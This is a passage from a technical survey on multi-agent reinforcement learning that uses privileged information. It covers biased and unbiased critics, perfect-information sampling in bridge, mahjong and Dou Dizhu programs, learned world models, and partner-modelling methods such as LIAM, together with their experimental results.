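Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proved the general result for a single agent. Let V(h) be the true expected reward after history h. This is the value that the actor's update needs. Averaging a state-only critic over the agent's belief doesn't generally give that value, but averaging a critic that sees both the history and the state does:

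Σₛ b(s|h) V(s) ≠ V(h) in general

Σₛ b(s|h) V(h, s) = V(h) always

The first line holds because two different histories can lead to the same belief, for example if a robot looks round a room clockwise or anticlockwise. A policy may still act differently after each, so their true values can differ. When they do, the average of V(s) must be wrong for at least one history, because it depends only on the belief and is the same for both. The second line holds because V(h, s) includes both the history, which determines what the agent will do, and the state, which determines how the world will respond.

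V(s) also has a more basic problem: without the time step, it may not have a definite value, because the future reward from a state depends on what the agent has seen so far, which changes over an episode. Lyu and colleagues solve this by defining V(s) as an average over all the times the agents visit the state, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount. They extend the result to teams, where h becomes the joint history of all agents.

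One worked example is Dec-Tiger, with two agents that listen twice and then open a door. At the start, the true value of listening is −16.2, with −4 from listening and −12.2 from opening the doors. The state-only critic gives −18.2 because two of every three visits to a state end in listening, so it values the game as if the agents listened three times on average instead of twice. The error is much larger later on. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is worth about 17.9, but the critic's value for listening is still −18.2.

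Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight single-agent tasks, with 20 training runs for each setting. In the two versions of Heaven-Hell, the agent must choose between two exits, one good and one bad, and can find out which is which by first visiting a priest in a dead end. Only agents with a history-state critic learned to solve these tasks. At the fork between the exits, that critic gave a higher value if the agent had already visited the priest, while the state-only critic gave the same value either way.

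The state-only critic also failed in two mazes where the agent had to remember a colour. In a cleaning task, its agents learned and then got worse. It did well on only one of the eight tasks. The history-state critic was the best or among the best on all eight.

### The harm comes from bootstrapping

A state-only critic does no such harm if training uses it only as a baseline. Suppose the update replaces r + γV(after) with G, the total reward that the agent actually collected from that step to the end of the episode. The actor then learns from G − V(s). For a given history, the actor's choice doesn't depend on the hidden state, so subtracting V(s) raises or lowers the scores of all its actions equally. On average, this has no effect on what the actor learns:

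Σₐ π(a|h) V(s) ∇log π(a|h) = V(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|h) = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and the last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. As Amato notes, a baseline can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's action. In Dec-Tiger, G for the first round of listening includes the rewards the agents later get at the doors, so listening is credited correctly. The state-only critic then affects only the noise in the updates.

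The bias comes from bootstrapping, which is using the critic's own estimate, V(after), in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet. Developers bootstrap because full returns vary a lot between episodes. A common compromise is to add up the actual rewards for several steps and bootstrap from there. If the agents listen for five rounds before opening a door, the first round gets credit for the result only if those steps include the opening. COMA's subtraction doesn't remove the bias, because the value it subtracts from also comes from the critic.

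### More information, noisier updates

Lyu and colleagues proved that a critic that takes the joint history of all agents, which is correct on average, gives each actor the same expected update as separate critics that each take one agent's history. The joint critic distinguishes between the partners' possible histories, but the actor can't, so its updates average over those histories. This is an average of rewards, unlike the average that a student learns from a teacher, so it points each actor towards actions that lead to high reward given what that actor knows.

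A joint critic doesn't help agents find a good joint plan that requires both of them to change at once. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. While both choose at random, the first action earns agent 1 an average of −6.3 and the third earns 3.7. The joint critic's estimates include the 11, but agent 1's updates still favour the third action. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, both agents settled on the third action, which earns 5.

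The joint critic's updates are also noisier. In another example from Lyu and colleagues, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the partner picks a drink at random, the first agent's own critic values cereal at 1.5. A joint critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink. The average is still 1.5, but the actor needs more samples to estimate it. Adding the state can only increase this variance. These proofs assume that every critic has learned its values perfectly, which real critics never do, so Lyu and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with 20 runs per method.

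| Task | Critics compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | Own history, joint history | Own history did better |
| Cleaner: cover a maze with two paths | Own history, joint history | Own history did better; with joint history, both agents took the same path |
| Capture Target: catch a moving target together | Own history, joint history | Joint history fell behind when the grid grew from 6×6 to 12×12 |
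| Move Box: push a box to a near target (10) or a far one (100) | Own history, joint history, state | Only state-only agents reached the far target |
| Recycling: collect large items together | Joint history, state, history-state | None learned to collect large items |
| Predator and Prey | Histories, state, history-state | History-state did best, especially late in training |

Own-history and joint-history critics performed about equally on most other tasks. Dec-Tiger shows how noise can harm teamwork even when the critic is right on average. Agents with a joint-history critic gave up listening and opened an agreed door on the first step, for an average return of −15. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates that kept changing both policies. Listening helps only if the partner reliably opens the same door afterwards, and a partner whose policy keeps changing isn't reliable. This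 comparison didn't include a state-only critic, so it is evidence about variance and not about the bias in the worked example.

Bias can occasionally help, as it did in Move Box. The agents with unbiased critics settled for the near target because neither gained by heading for the far one alone, and the state-only critic's errors seem to have pushed the agents out of this local optimum. The same critic didn't help in Recycling, where each agent had to infer its partner's battery level from past observations.

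Lyu and colleagues recommend the history-state critic for an unfamiliar task. Its updates have the highest variance in theory, but in practice it learns accurate values more easily than critics that see only histories. When no simulator is available for centralised training, they recommend own-history critics.

### Why state critics did well in StarCraft

State-only critics became standard largely because they worked. The main test was the first version of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one combat unit. Lyu and colleagues ran COMA on it with different critics, and the state-only version did best in most scenarios.

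They explain this by what the agents can observe. Each agent sees its own condition and every unit within a certain range, without noise. Units outside that range and earlier observations rarely affect what it should do next. The critic can therefore predict almost everything about how the agents will act from the current state, which it could not do in Dec-Tiger. The bias is small, and the critic benefits from a short, accurate input. The same reasoning applies to the simple simulated worlds in which MADDPG's developers tested it.

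A task can hide a lot from its agents without requiring them to find any of it out. In one grid task, two agents must meet without being able to see each other. They can both walk to the centre and wait, which requires no memory and no information about the partner. A benchmark made of such tasks can't show whether a method teaches agents to find things out. High scores on it are good evidence that the method will work on similar tasks, but little evidence that it will work on tasks where agents must ask, remember or work out what a partner knows.

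A benchmark is a poor test of a state-only critic if agents with almost no memory can match the best scores on it. Developers can check for this by training such agents too. Baisero and Amato included agents that received only the last two or four actions and observations. These agents did poorly on most of the eight tasks, which shows that those tasks required memory or a search for information.

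The check isn't a guarantee, because a state-only critic can be biased even for an agent that needs no memory. In another of Baisero and Amato's examples, the world is either good or bad, with equal probability. The agent always sees a "good" signal in the good world, and sees "good" or "bad" at random in the bad one. It repeats the signal it sees and earns 1 whenever it answers "good". After one "good" signal, it is certain to earn 1 on that step. A state-only critic values that step at 1 in the good world and ½ in the bad one, because it averages over signals the agent might have seen. The agent now believes the world is good with probability two-thirds, so the critic's values average to 5/6 instead of the correct 1.

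### When adding the state helps

If V(h) is what the actor needs, it isn't obvious why giving the critic the state as well as the history should help. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state summarizes the history. The true state is one sample from the agent's belief, so the critic doesn't have to infer as much of that belief from a long history. They argue that, in theory, any other state sampled from the same belief would work equally well.

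Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) give a more precise reason in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, which applies when the agent's memory is imperfect. Two histories that lead to different beliefs can leave the same summary, z, in the agent's memory. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem remembers only the last growl. After hearing left, left, right, it should believe there is an 85% chance that the tiger is behind the left door. After a single growl on the right, it should believe that chance is 15%. Its memory is the same in both cases, so a critic that sees only this memory has to give both the same value.

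Lambrechts and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error of two critics, one that sees only the agent's memory z and one that also sees the state s. Both bounds include errors from limited training and from the limited set of functions the critic can represent. The bound for the memory-only critic has an extra term, which grows with the distance between b(s|h), the belief about the state given the full history, and b(s|z), the belief given only the memory. This term is zero for the critic that also sees the state. The memory determines the agent's next action and the state determines its consequences, so the two together are enough to predict what follows, but a critic that sees only one of them lacks part of that information.

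The state should therefore help most when the agent's memory loses a lot of information, including early in training, before a recurrent network has learned what to remember. However, the actor can't reproduce differences in value that depend on the hidden state, and the error from this mismatch may grow. The analysis covers a single agent with a fixed form of memory and a linear critic. In a team, the critic would need every agent's memory as well as the state, since a partner's next action depends on that partner's memory.

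## Card and tile games learned with all hands visible

Bridge programs used hidden information to judge actions long before privileged critics existed. In bridge, two pairs of partners compete to win tricks, and each player starts with 13 cards. One player, the declarer, plays both their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up on the table. The declarer must guess how the other 26 cards are split between the two opponents.

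Perfect-information sampling, also known as perfect information Monte Carlo, is one way for a program to choose the declarer's next card. The program deals the hidden cards at random many times, always consistent with what it has seen. For each deal, it calculates the result of playing each legal card if all the players could see every hand and played perfectly. It then plays the card with the best average result. The program never sees the real hidden cards, but it plans as if everyone will see them for the rest of the game.

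Ginsberg (2001) describes a bridge program that works this way in *GIB*. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) report in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* that Ginsberg considered earlier bridge programs "hopelessly weak", and that by 2001 GIB played at roughly the level of human experts.

### Two errors that more sampling doesn't fix

Frank and Basin (1998), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, identified two errors in this method that remain however many deals the program samples. They called one strategy fusion. Suppose either opponent is equally likely to hold a missing queen. The declarer can play for the queen on the left or on the right, and wins only by guessing correctly. A safer line of play wins 80% of the time, wherever the queen is.

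When the program solves a sampled deal with all hands open, it knows where the queen is and always guesses correctly. The guess therefore wins in every deal and gets a value of 1, which beats the safer line's 0.8. At the table, the guess is worth only 0.5. If c is the side the declarer chooses and V(s, c) is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, the program computes the first of these quantities when it needs the second:

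Σₛ b(s|h) max_c V(s, c) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

max_c Σₛ b(s|h) V(s, c) = ½

The program picks the best side in each state and averages the results, but a real player has to pick one side for both. As Long and colleagues point out, the program's method leads to a bad move only if a better one is available. If the safer line won 40% of the time, the program would still overvalue the guess but would be right to choose it.

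Non-locality, the other error, is about what an opponent's actions reveal. Suppose an opponent has a 50% chance of holding a certain ace and, with the ace in hand, would lead it 90% of the time. The opponent leads something else. By Bayes' rule,

P(ace | no ace lead) = (½ × 0.1) / (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1) = 1/11

A program that samples from all the unseen cards still gives this opponent the ace in half of its deals. A play that works whenever the opponent lacks the ace would succeed 91% of the time, but the program estimates its success rate at 50% and chooses a play that works 60% of the time.

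This is an error about another agent because the program leaves the opponent's policy, π₂, out of its belief update and so treats the lead as unrelated to the opponent's cards. "Non-locality" means that the value of a position in the tree of possible games depends not only on what can follow it, as it does with open hands, but also on what the opponent could have done earlier and didn't.

A program can reduce this error by giving more weight to deals that fit the play so far, but this requires a model of how the opponent plays. *ScrofaZero* (2021), a program for the trick-taking game Gongzhu, weights its sampled hands. Its network trained with all hands visible, which made training faster and more stable, though the paper acknowledges that this may downplay bluffing. A bluff only works on a player who can't see the hidden cards, and every player in training could see them.

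GIB's search also unrealistically treated the opponents as if they could see every card. Ginsberg later improved the declarer's play by searching over whole sets of deals, which took better account of what the declarer couldn't see, but the defenders in that search still knew every card. Long and colleagues report that the change gained only 0.1 IMPs per deal on bridge's standard scoring scale.

### Why the averaging often works anyway

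Long and colleagues wanted to know why a method with such obvious faults plays so well. For each setting, they generated 10,000 small artificial games with eight moves, 64 possible deals and a payoff of 1 or −1. They then played the sampling program against an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a player the game's theoretical value whatever the opponent does.

The program did worst when the last move often decided the game. With open hands it can always get that move right, so careful play earlier appears to gain little. It did very well when players' hidden information came out quickly, since the real game soon became one with open hands too.

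Skat and hearts, two trick-taking games, suit the method in both respects. Every card played reveals something, and in 80% to nearly 100% of the late positions that Long and colleagues sampled, all the remaining moves led to the same result. They estimated from the artificial games that the program would lose about 0.1 points per game of skat against an equilibrium player.

In a check of real skat endgames with three tricks left, about 15% were still undecided, and the program's mistakes lost it 0.42 tournament points per undecided deal. That is about 11 points over a tournament of 180 deals, where luck alone typically moves a player's score by hundreds. The check covers only the end of the game, when few cards are still hidden.

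Poker is different because betting doesn't reveal cards. In Kuhn poker, a three-card version, the sampling program moving second won 0.056 bets per game against an equilibrium player, the best possible result. Against an opponent that knew how the program played and exploited it, the program lost 0.166 bets per game. A good score against one strong opponent therefore doesn't show that the program reads its opponents well. Long and colleagues left open how much a similar opponent could gain in the larger games.

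### Suphx: removing the hidden tiles gradually

A network can learn from open-hand solutions instead of computing them during the game. *Bridge to Explainable AI* reports that the developers of the bridge program NooK had a solver play deals with all hands visible and trained a network to copy its decisions without seeing the opponents' cards. NooK used the network only for the first few tricks, then switched to sampling and probabilistic logic. It beat the records of eight world champions, as Brogan reports in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*.

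In mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles, each trying to be the first to complete a winning hand. On average, more than 10⁴⁸ arrangements of the hidden tiles fit what a player can see. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) found that an agent that sees all the hidden tiles, called the oracle, quickly becomes extremely strong, but that the imitation gap is too large for an ordinary agent to learn well just by copying it.

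Their alternative, oracle guiding, turns the oracle into an ordinary agent. The network receives the visible features and a masked version of the hidden ones, which are the opponents' tiles and the tiles still to be drawn. The mask keeps each hidden feature with probability γₜ and otherwise sets it to zero. The oracle first trains with γₜ = 1, and γₜ then falls gradually to 0, leaving the network with only visible information. Throughout, the network learns from the rewards of its own play rather than by trying to match a better-informed teacher.

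The missing queen shows what the schedule should do to strategy fusion. If the declarer sees the queen's position with probability γ at the moment of guessing, the guess is worth

γ × 1 + (1 − γ) × ½ = (1 + γ)/2

Once γ drops below 0.6, this falls below 0.8, the value of the safer line, so reinforcement learning starts to favour that line. An agent that still overvalues guesses when γ reaches 0 needs further training. Li and colleagues continued training, but it was unstable and brought no improvement until they cut the learning rate to a tenth and discarded moves whose probability had risen too much since the data were collected.

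To measure the gain from oracle guiding, Li and colleagues trained agents with and without it on 1.5 million games each, then tested both in a million games against three deliberately undertrained opponents. The agent with oracle guiding reached a higher stable rank, an estimate of a player's long-term level, but they show the gain only in a chart, without giving a number.

The finished program, Suphx, played 5,760 games on Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong site, and reached a stable rank of 8.74 dan. Top human players averaged 7.46, and the two best earlier programs reached 6.59 and 6.64. Suphx's deal-in rate, which measures how often a player's discard completes an opponent's winning hand, was 10.1%, against 11.4% and 12.2% for the earlier programs. Avoiding such discards requires some idea of what the opponents are collecting, so the deal-in rate is the paper's closest measure of how well a program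 models other players. But the programs differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from oracle guiding.

Li and colleagues also tried sampling hidden tiles at the start of a round. Copies of the agent played out 100,000 random deals, and the agent then adjusted its policy to suit its starting hand. Unlike the players in GIB's imagined deals, these copies saw only their own tiles, so the simulations didn't involve strategy fusion. Nobody had acted yet, so the sampling left out no evidence from opponents' moves. On a few hundred starting hands, the adjusted agent beat the unadjusted one 66% of the time, but the method was too slow for Tenhou.

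In preliminary experiments, training the oracle and the ordinary agent together while limiting how much they could differ also worked "quite well". This is consistent with the results for teachers that stay close to what their students can do.

### PerfectDou: hidden hands for the critic

In *PerfectDou*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) never gave the policy the hidden cards. Their program plays Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" team up against a "landlord", and the first player to get rid of all their cards wins for their side. The peasants can't see each other's hands, so each has to work out from the play how to help the other.

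During training, the critic received everything the policy received, plus the other two players' hands and the minimum number of turns each would need to play out their cards. Because its input included recent moves as well as the hidden cards, it is similar to history-state critics, which avoid the bias of state-only critics.

The rewards used hidden cards too. Yang and colleagues compared the minimum number of turns the landlord needed to finish with the number needed by the peasant closer to finishing, and rewarded each side for improving its relative position. If the landlord needs five turns and the peasants need three and seven, the peasants are two turns ahead. When the landlord makes a play that no one can beat, their lead shrinks to one turn, so the landlord gains reward and both peasants lose some. A peasant with a poor hand can therefore earn reward by helping a partner who is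 about to finish.

PerfectDou played DouZero, previously the strongest program, on 10,000 deals, each played from both sides. It won 54.3% of the games and scored 0.143 points more per game. PerfectDou had trained for 2.5 billion steps and DouZero for about 10 billion. The next table shows how versions of PerfectDou trained for 1 billion steps did against the fully trained DouZero.

| Critic sees all hands | Extra rewards based on all hands | Games won | Points per game |
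|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 52.4% | 0.014 |
| No | Yes | 48.6% | −0.057 |
| Yes | No | 54.0% | −0.201 |
| No | No | 34.6% | −0.709 |

The privileged critic raises the share of games won from 34.6% to 54.0% without the extra rewards, but by less than four percentage points with them. The critic and the rewards both supply information about how close each player is to winning, so adding the second helps much less than adding the first. The version in the second row has no privileged critic, but its rewards still come from hidden cards. The extra rewards also reduced defeats that lost many points, which is why the version in the third row wins more games than the full program but loses points.

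Yang and colleagues observe that PerfectDou's peasants cooperate better than DouZero's and that PerfectDou is better at guessing what other players hold. They infer this from its play and did not directly test its predictions about hidden cards. Each PerfectDou peasant also always had another PerfectDou agent as its partner, so their teamwork may depend partly on conventions they share.

*DouZero+* (2022) added an explicit opponent model to DouZero, but Yang and colleagues describe its improvement as limited. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced VRPO, a method that overtook PerfectDou with about 40% as many training steps. VRPO used only the result of each game as a reward, so strong play in Dou Dizhu doesn't require extra rewards based on hidden cards.

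### NashDreamer: separating the rules from the opponent

Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, use privileged information to keep an opponent's habits out of an agent's model of the game. Their agents learn this world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practise in games it generates. They therefore need fewer real games, which can be slow or expensive to play.

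The difficulty is that an agent that sees only its own actions can't tell the rules from the opponent's behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent has mostly played scissors. The agent's data show that rock usually wins, and a world model that doesn't receive the opponent's move learns this as if it were a rule. If R(a₁, a₂) is the true reward for a pair of moves, such a model learns

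R̂(a₁) = Σ R(a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂), summed over the opponent's moves a₂

The opponent's policy, π₂, is now part of the predicted reward, so the prediction becomes wrong as soon as the opponent changes. Holeček and Lisý call this "policy-physics entanglement". A centralised model, which receives both players' moves in training, can learn R itself. There are nine pairs of moves, so a simple table would need only nine examples.

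They tested this on a version of rock-paper-scissors with double stakes for one of the three moves, training each kind of model ten times. Both kinds learned when the game ends and which moves are legal within 100 training steps. Both also learned to predict the players' observations, the centralised model in about 200 steps and the decentralised one in about 600. Only the centralised model learned to predict the rewards. Its error fell to zero, while the decentralised model's error rose during training and ended at about 1.0, in a game where rewards range from −2 to 2. For comparison, always predicting a tie would give an average error of 0.96 if both players used the equilibrium strategy.

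Holeček and Lisý give a hypothetical example of how the same problem could lead to a confident error in Battleship, where each player hides a fleet on a grid. If past opponents' layouts happened to correlate with the agent's own, a decentralised model could infer the enemy fleet's position from where the agent put its own ships. After the first shot that contradicted this inference, the agent would be planning from a false position.

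In NashDreamer, the centralised model runs the imagined game, but each player's policy receives only that player's observations and actions. The players therefore face the same uncertainty in imagined games as in real ones, unlike in perfect-information sampling. Privileged information supplies the rules, while a separate policy chooses the opponent's moves, so the rules stay correct when that policy changes.

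A model trained with all hands visible can still be inaccurate. In Leduc poker, which uses six cards, the default version of the model often failed to identify the players' private cards. When the game dealt cards, the model assigned 43% of its probability to impossible outcomes. Tuning reduced this to 7%, though the model still sometimes dealt the same card to both players. Holeček and Lisý trace the original failure to a part of the training loss that rewards the model for keeping its internal state predictable, so ignoring a random deal can produce a lower loss than representing it.

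The method worked better in other games. In a version of noughts and crosses where players can't see each other's marks, it matched the final result of the same learning algorithm without a world model, using about a quarter as many real moves. In Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards each, the two versions were almost exactly even when they played each other. Holeček and Lisý then trained new opponents to exploit each one. Summed over both seats, these opponents could gain 0.168 against NashDreamer and 0.356 against the version without a world model. NashDreamer trains its players toward a strategy that no opponent can exploit, rather than to predict a particular opponent's habits, so they are less vulnerable when a new opponent behaves unlike the ones in training.

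## Predicting a partner from one's own observations

Training can also use a partner's private data only as a prediction target. The agent receives only its own history and predicts what its partner sees and does, and training corrects the prediction. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) introduced such a method in *Local Information Opponent Modelling Using Variational Autoencoders*. Their 2021 paper, *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed it into LIAM (local information agent modelling), the clearest attempt to turn privileged data into a model of others that works without that data.

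### The partner's view as a training target

LIAM's encoder is a recurrent network that reads agent 1's own observations and actions, h₁, and compresses them into a code, z. In the 2020 version, z had between 5 and 10 numbers. A decoder receives only z and has to reconstruct what agent 2 observes at that moment, o₂, and the action it takes, a₂. At each step, the two networks learn by reducing

L = ‖ô₂(z) − o₂‖² − log p(a₂ | z)

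where ô₂(z) is the decoder's guess at the observation and p(a₂ | z) is the probability it gave to the action that agent 2 took. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains a policy whose input is z and agent 1's current observation.

After training, developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder and the policy. Neither received privileged input, so Agent 1 loses nothing it relied on, unlike the football robot, which lost access to the ball's true position. Agent 1 also chooses its own actions throughout training, so it doesn't learn to mistake them for evidence about hidden facts, as a privileged teacher's student can.

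Giving the decoder more privileged data can make the encoder worse. In one of LIAM's tasks, only the partner can see agent 1's colour, which stays the same for a whole episode. If the decoder also received the partner's previous observation, it could copy the colour from there, and the encoder would not need to infer it. Papoudakis and colleagues therefore withheld that observation in a variant of LIAM, accepting less accurate reconstructions to get a more informative z.

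### When the history doesn't settle the answer

Squared error leads to an average here too. If z retains everything relevant in the history, the best guess is

ô₂(z) = Σₛ b(s|h₁) o₂(s)

This is the averaging formula for students, with the partner's observation in place of the teacher's action. How much harm the averaging does depends on how the numbers encode the observation. If (1, 0, 0) stands for red, (0, 1, 0) for green and (0, 0, 1) for blue, a guess of (0.7, 0, 0.3) is exactly a belief of 70% red and 30% blue. When the numbers encode a position, the mean can be badly misleading. If the partner is equally likely to be in column 3 or column 17 of a grid, the best guess is the mean, column 10, where the partner certainly isn't.

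The policy receives z, not the guess, and z could in principle record that there are two possibilities. But the observation loss doesn't train the encoder to distinguish "column 3 or 17" from "certainly column 10", because the best guess is the same for both. An agent that needs to meet its partner should search both sides in the first case and walk to column 10 in the second. The action term trains the encoder to distinguish the two cases only if the partner would act differently in them. In the 2020 version, Papoudakis and colleagues didn't let the reward signal change the encoder, so the policy's own learning couldn't correct this either.

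### Three tasks with ten partners each

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM on three tasks, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents. They chose one of the ten at random for each episode and didn't tell the learner which.

In double speaker-listener, two agents must each go to the landmark that matches their own colour. Each agent can see only the other's colour, so each has to tell the other which colour it sees by sending one of five symbols. Different partners use different codes, so a symbol that means red from one partner may mean something else from another.

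Level-based foraging puts two agents and four pieces of food on a 20×20 grid. An agent can pick up food alone if its level is high enough, and otherwise needs its partner beside it. Some of the fixed partners follow simple rules, such as going to the closest food, while others were trained with reinforcement learning.

In predator-prey, the learner is the prey and the fixed policies control three predators. Some predators chase the prey, and others chase the nearest agent or another predator.

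The experiments compared LIAM with an agent that had no model of others and with a full-information agent, which also receives the other agents' observations and actions during execution. LIAM achieved higher returns than the agent with no model. In double speaker-listener, a method that learned to identify which of the ten policies it faced had returns very close to LIAM's.

In one episode of double speaker-listener, LIAM's reconstruction of the partner's view at step 7 wrongly showed the agent's own colour as blue. After step 10, when the agent had seen how its partner reacted, the reconstruction showed the correct colour. Over many episodes of this task, LIAM predicted more than 90% of the partner's actions correctly after ten steps. Accuracy was lower in level-based foraging, where the partner is often out of sight. In the 2020 version of that task, an agent saw four cells in each direction,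 which is at most 81 of the 400 cells.

The way Papoudakis and colleagues built the partners may explain how a reaction can reveal a colour. They paired each of ten ways of moving with its own message code, so an agent that recognises how its partner moves also knows how to read its messages. This inference works only because of that pairing. If a new partner combined a familiar way of moving with a different code, the agent would confidently reach the wrong answer.

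A further experiment combined each of ten ways of moving with each of ten codes to make 100 partners, so a partner's movement gave no information about its code. LIAM's lead over the method that identifies policies grew considerably, which is some evidence that LIAM doesn't depend on inferring the code from movement. However, all 100 partners were also used in training, so the experiment didn't test LIAM with unfamiliar partners.

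### How far the result reaches

The 2021 experiments therefore show that LIAM can model partners it has trained with. The 2020 version did include a test with unknown partners, which gave these average returns (higher is better):

| Task | No model | Model from own history | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-listener | −19.39 | −6.94 | −6.15 |
| Double speaker-listener | −28.24 | −20.82 | −15.93 |
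| Level-based foraging | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

In the first task, where the learner only listens, the model closes 94% of the gap between no model and full information. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2020 encoder also received the agent's reward at every step, and the reward in this task is the negative distance to the correct landmark. When Papoudakis and colleagues removed each input in turn, the reward mattered most, because the agent could move in whichever direction raised it. Such an agent can succeed with an unknown speaker without understanding the messages. The 2021 encoder no longer uses the reward.

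Double speaker-listener is better evidence because removing the reward made little difference there. Agents with and without a model did about equally well with familiar partners, but with unknown partners, the model closed 60% of the gap between agents without one and agents with full information.

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) used the same loss in a method called POAM, whose single-agent version is equivalent to LIAM. It tested POAM with new partners trained by the same five learning algorithms as the training partners, but in separate runs. Returns fell with the new partners, both for POAM and for the same agents without a partner model. POAM stayed significantly ahead in three of five tasks and slightly ahead in the other two. The Hanabi experiments in the next section show that agents can fail much more severely with partners whose conventions they have never encountered.

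LIAM's partners were also easy to model because, in level-based foraging and predator-prey, their fixed policies saw everything. Reconstructing their view therefore amounts to estimating the state, so these tasks can't test whether LIAM can detect that a partner has missed something. In the 2020 paper's formal set-up, a partner chooses its action from its current observation alone. A partner with a memory would act on its whole history, h₂, which the decoder never has to reconstruct.

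Papoudakis and colleagues point out that if the other agent's actions don't affect what the learner observes, the learner's history contains no evidence about those actions. The decoder then learns only the average over the training partners, however much it is trained.

### Better predictions don't always earn more

Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *TransAM*, replaced LIAM's recurrent encoder with a transformer, which can refer directly to any step in its input. They kept the same kind of loss and tested the result on predator-prey, level-based foraging, the cooking game Overcooked, and a navigation task in which three agents must cover three landmarks. TransAM matched or beat a full-information agent on all four, and LIAM did about as well. The full-information agent could have ignored its extra information, so where it scored lower, it had learned less well in the 10 million training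 steps. Its score is therefore a useful reference but doesn't set an upper limit on how well the other agents can do.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that better modelling is associated with higher returns, especially in cooperative tasks, but their comparison of four versions of TransAM on the navigation task supports this only weakly.

| Version | Return | Partners' actions predicted correctly |
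|---|---|---|
| Full TransAM | −48.76 | 85.7% |
| Reward, action and observation merged into one input | −48.94 | 78.7% |
| Decoder predicts actions only | −49.93 | 72.1% |
| Policy receives an average code for the whole history | −49.37 | 61.7% |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy falls by 24 percentage points but the return falls by about 1%. The version with the lowest return isn't the least accurate. A method called PEL predicted actions at least as well as TransAM on three of the four tasks, yet it had the lowest returns on most of them. LIAM predicted actions less accurately than most of the other methods but had much higher returns than PEL.

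One reason may be that a partner's observation contains a lot that the agent has no use for. Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*, argue that agents shouldn't try to reconstruct everything their partners see. Their method, SMPE², multiplies each feature of a partner's observation by a learned weight, w, between 0 and 1:

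L = ‖w · o₂ − w · ô₂(z)‖²

A feature that the agent can't predict from its own observation raises this loss, so its weight tends to fall. An extra critic that sees only the weighted features keeps weights high for features that help predict reward. Another term stops all the weights from going to zero, because the loss would then vanish without any learning. In tests on foraging, warehouse and simple navigation tasks, SMPE² did better than leading methods.

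Other recent methods still reconstruct privileged data, but for whole teams. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets robots exchange messages during training and trains each one to reconstruct both the messages and the privileged state from its own observation. After training, the robots can coordinate without sending messages. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) splits a learned world model's internal representation into one part for the environment and one for the teammates, and trains the second part to predict the teammates' actions.

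All of these methods need a record of what the other agents did or saw. Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a record is hard to obtain when the partner is a person. Their encoder, CLAM, avoids privileged information by learning only from the agent's own observations. It is trained to give two excerpts from the same episode similar codes, and excerpts from different episodes different codes. Because the partner's policy stays the same throughout an episode, the codes come to reflect that policy. The paper reports returns at least 28% higher on cooperative and competitive tasks.

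### When reward alone is enough

A partner model computed from an agent's own history gives the agent no new information when it acts. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* notes that a recurrent agent without such a model could reach the same policy given enough training, and in two of the paper's five tasks the agents without a model caught up. Training the model on privileged information can only help the agent learn sooner what it could have learned from reward.

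Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for conditions under which training on reward alone leads agents to model their partners. They trained ordinary recurrent agents to play Overcooked, without a decoder or prediction target. Each partner could prepare ingredients and serve soup, but partners differed in how fast they did each job. The agent couldn't see these speeds, but it could use an extra action to tell its partner which of the two jobs to do.

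The agents learned to give each partner the job that partner was faster at. They did better than agents without memory and agents that had trained with a single partner. The test partners' speeds came from a different set than the training partners' speeds, though the two sets had two speeds in common. When the partner changed halfway through an episode to one with the opposite strengths, soup production dropped and then recovered as the agent reassigned the work.

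Mon-Williams and colleagues tested what the agents remembered by training simple linear classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the recurrent network's internal state. At the start of an episode, the classifiers did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. They did much worse on agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign jobs. Those agents' memories held even less information about their partners' speeds than the memories of agents that had trained with only one partner.

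An agent that can send its partner to the stove or the serving counter earns more reward if it knows where the partner is quicker. If the agent can't assign jobs, this knowledge changes few of its decisions, so training on reward does little to make the network store it. LIAM's loss would train the network to store it in either case.

In another experiment, agents did not need to see their partners directly. They observed only their own grid cell and whatever they were holding, and had to work with partners who acted at random to varying degrees. Recurrent agents trained with many such partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

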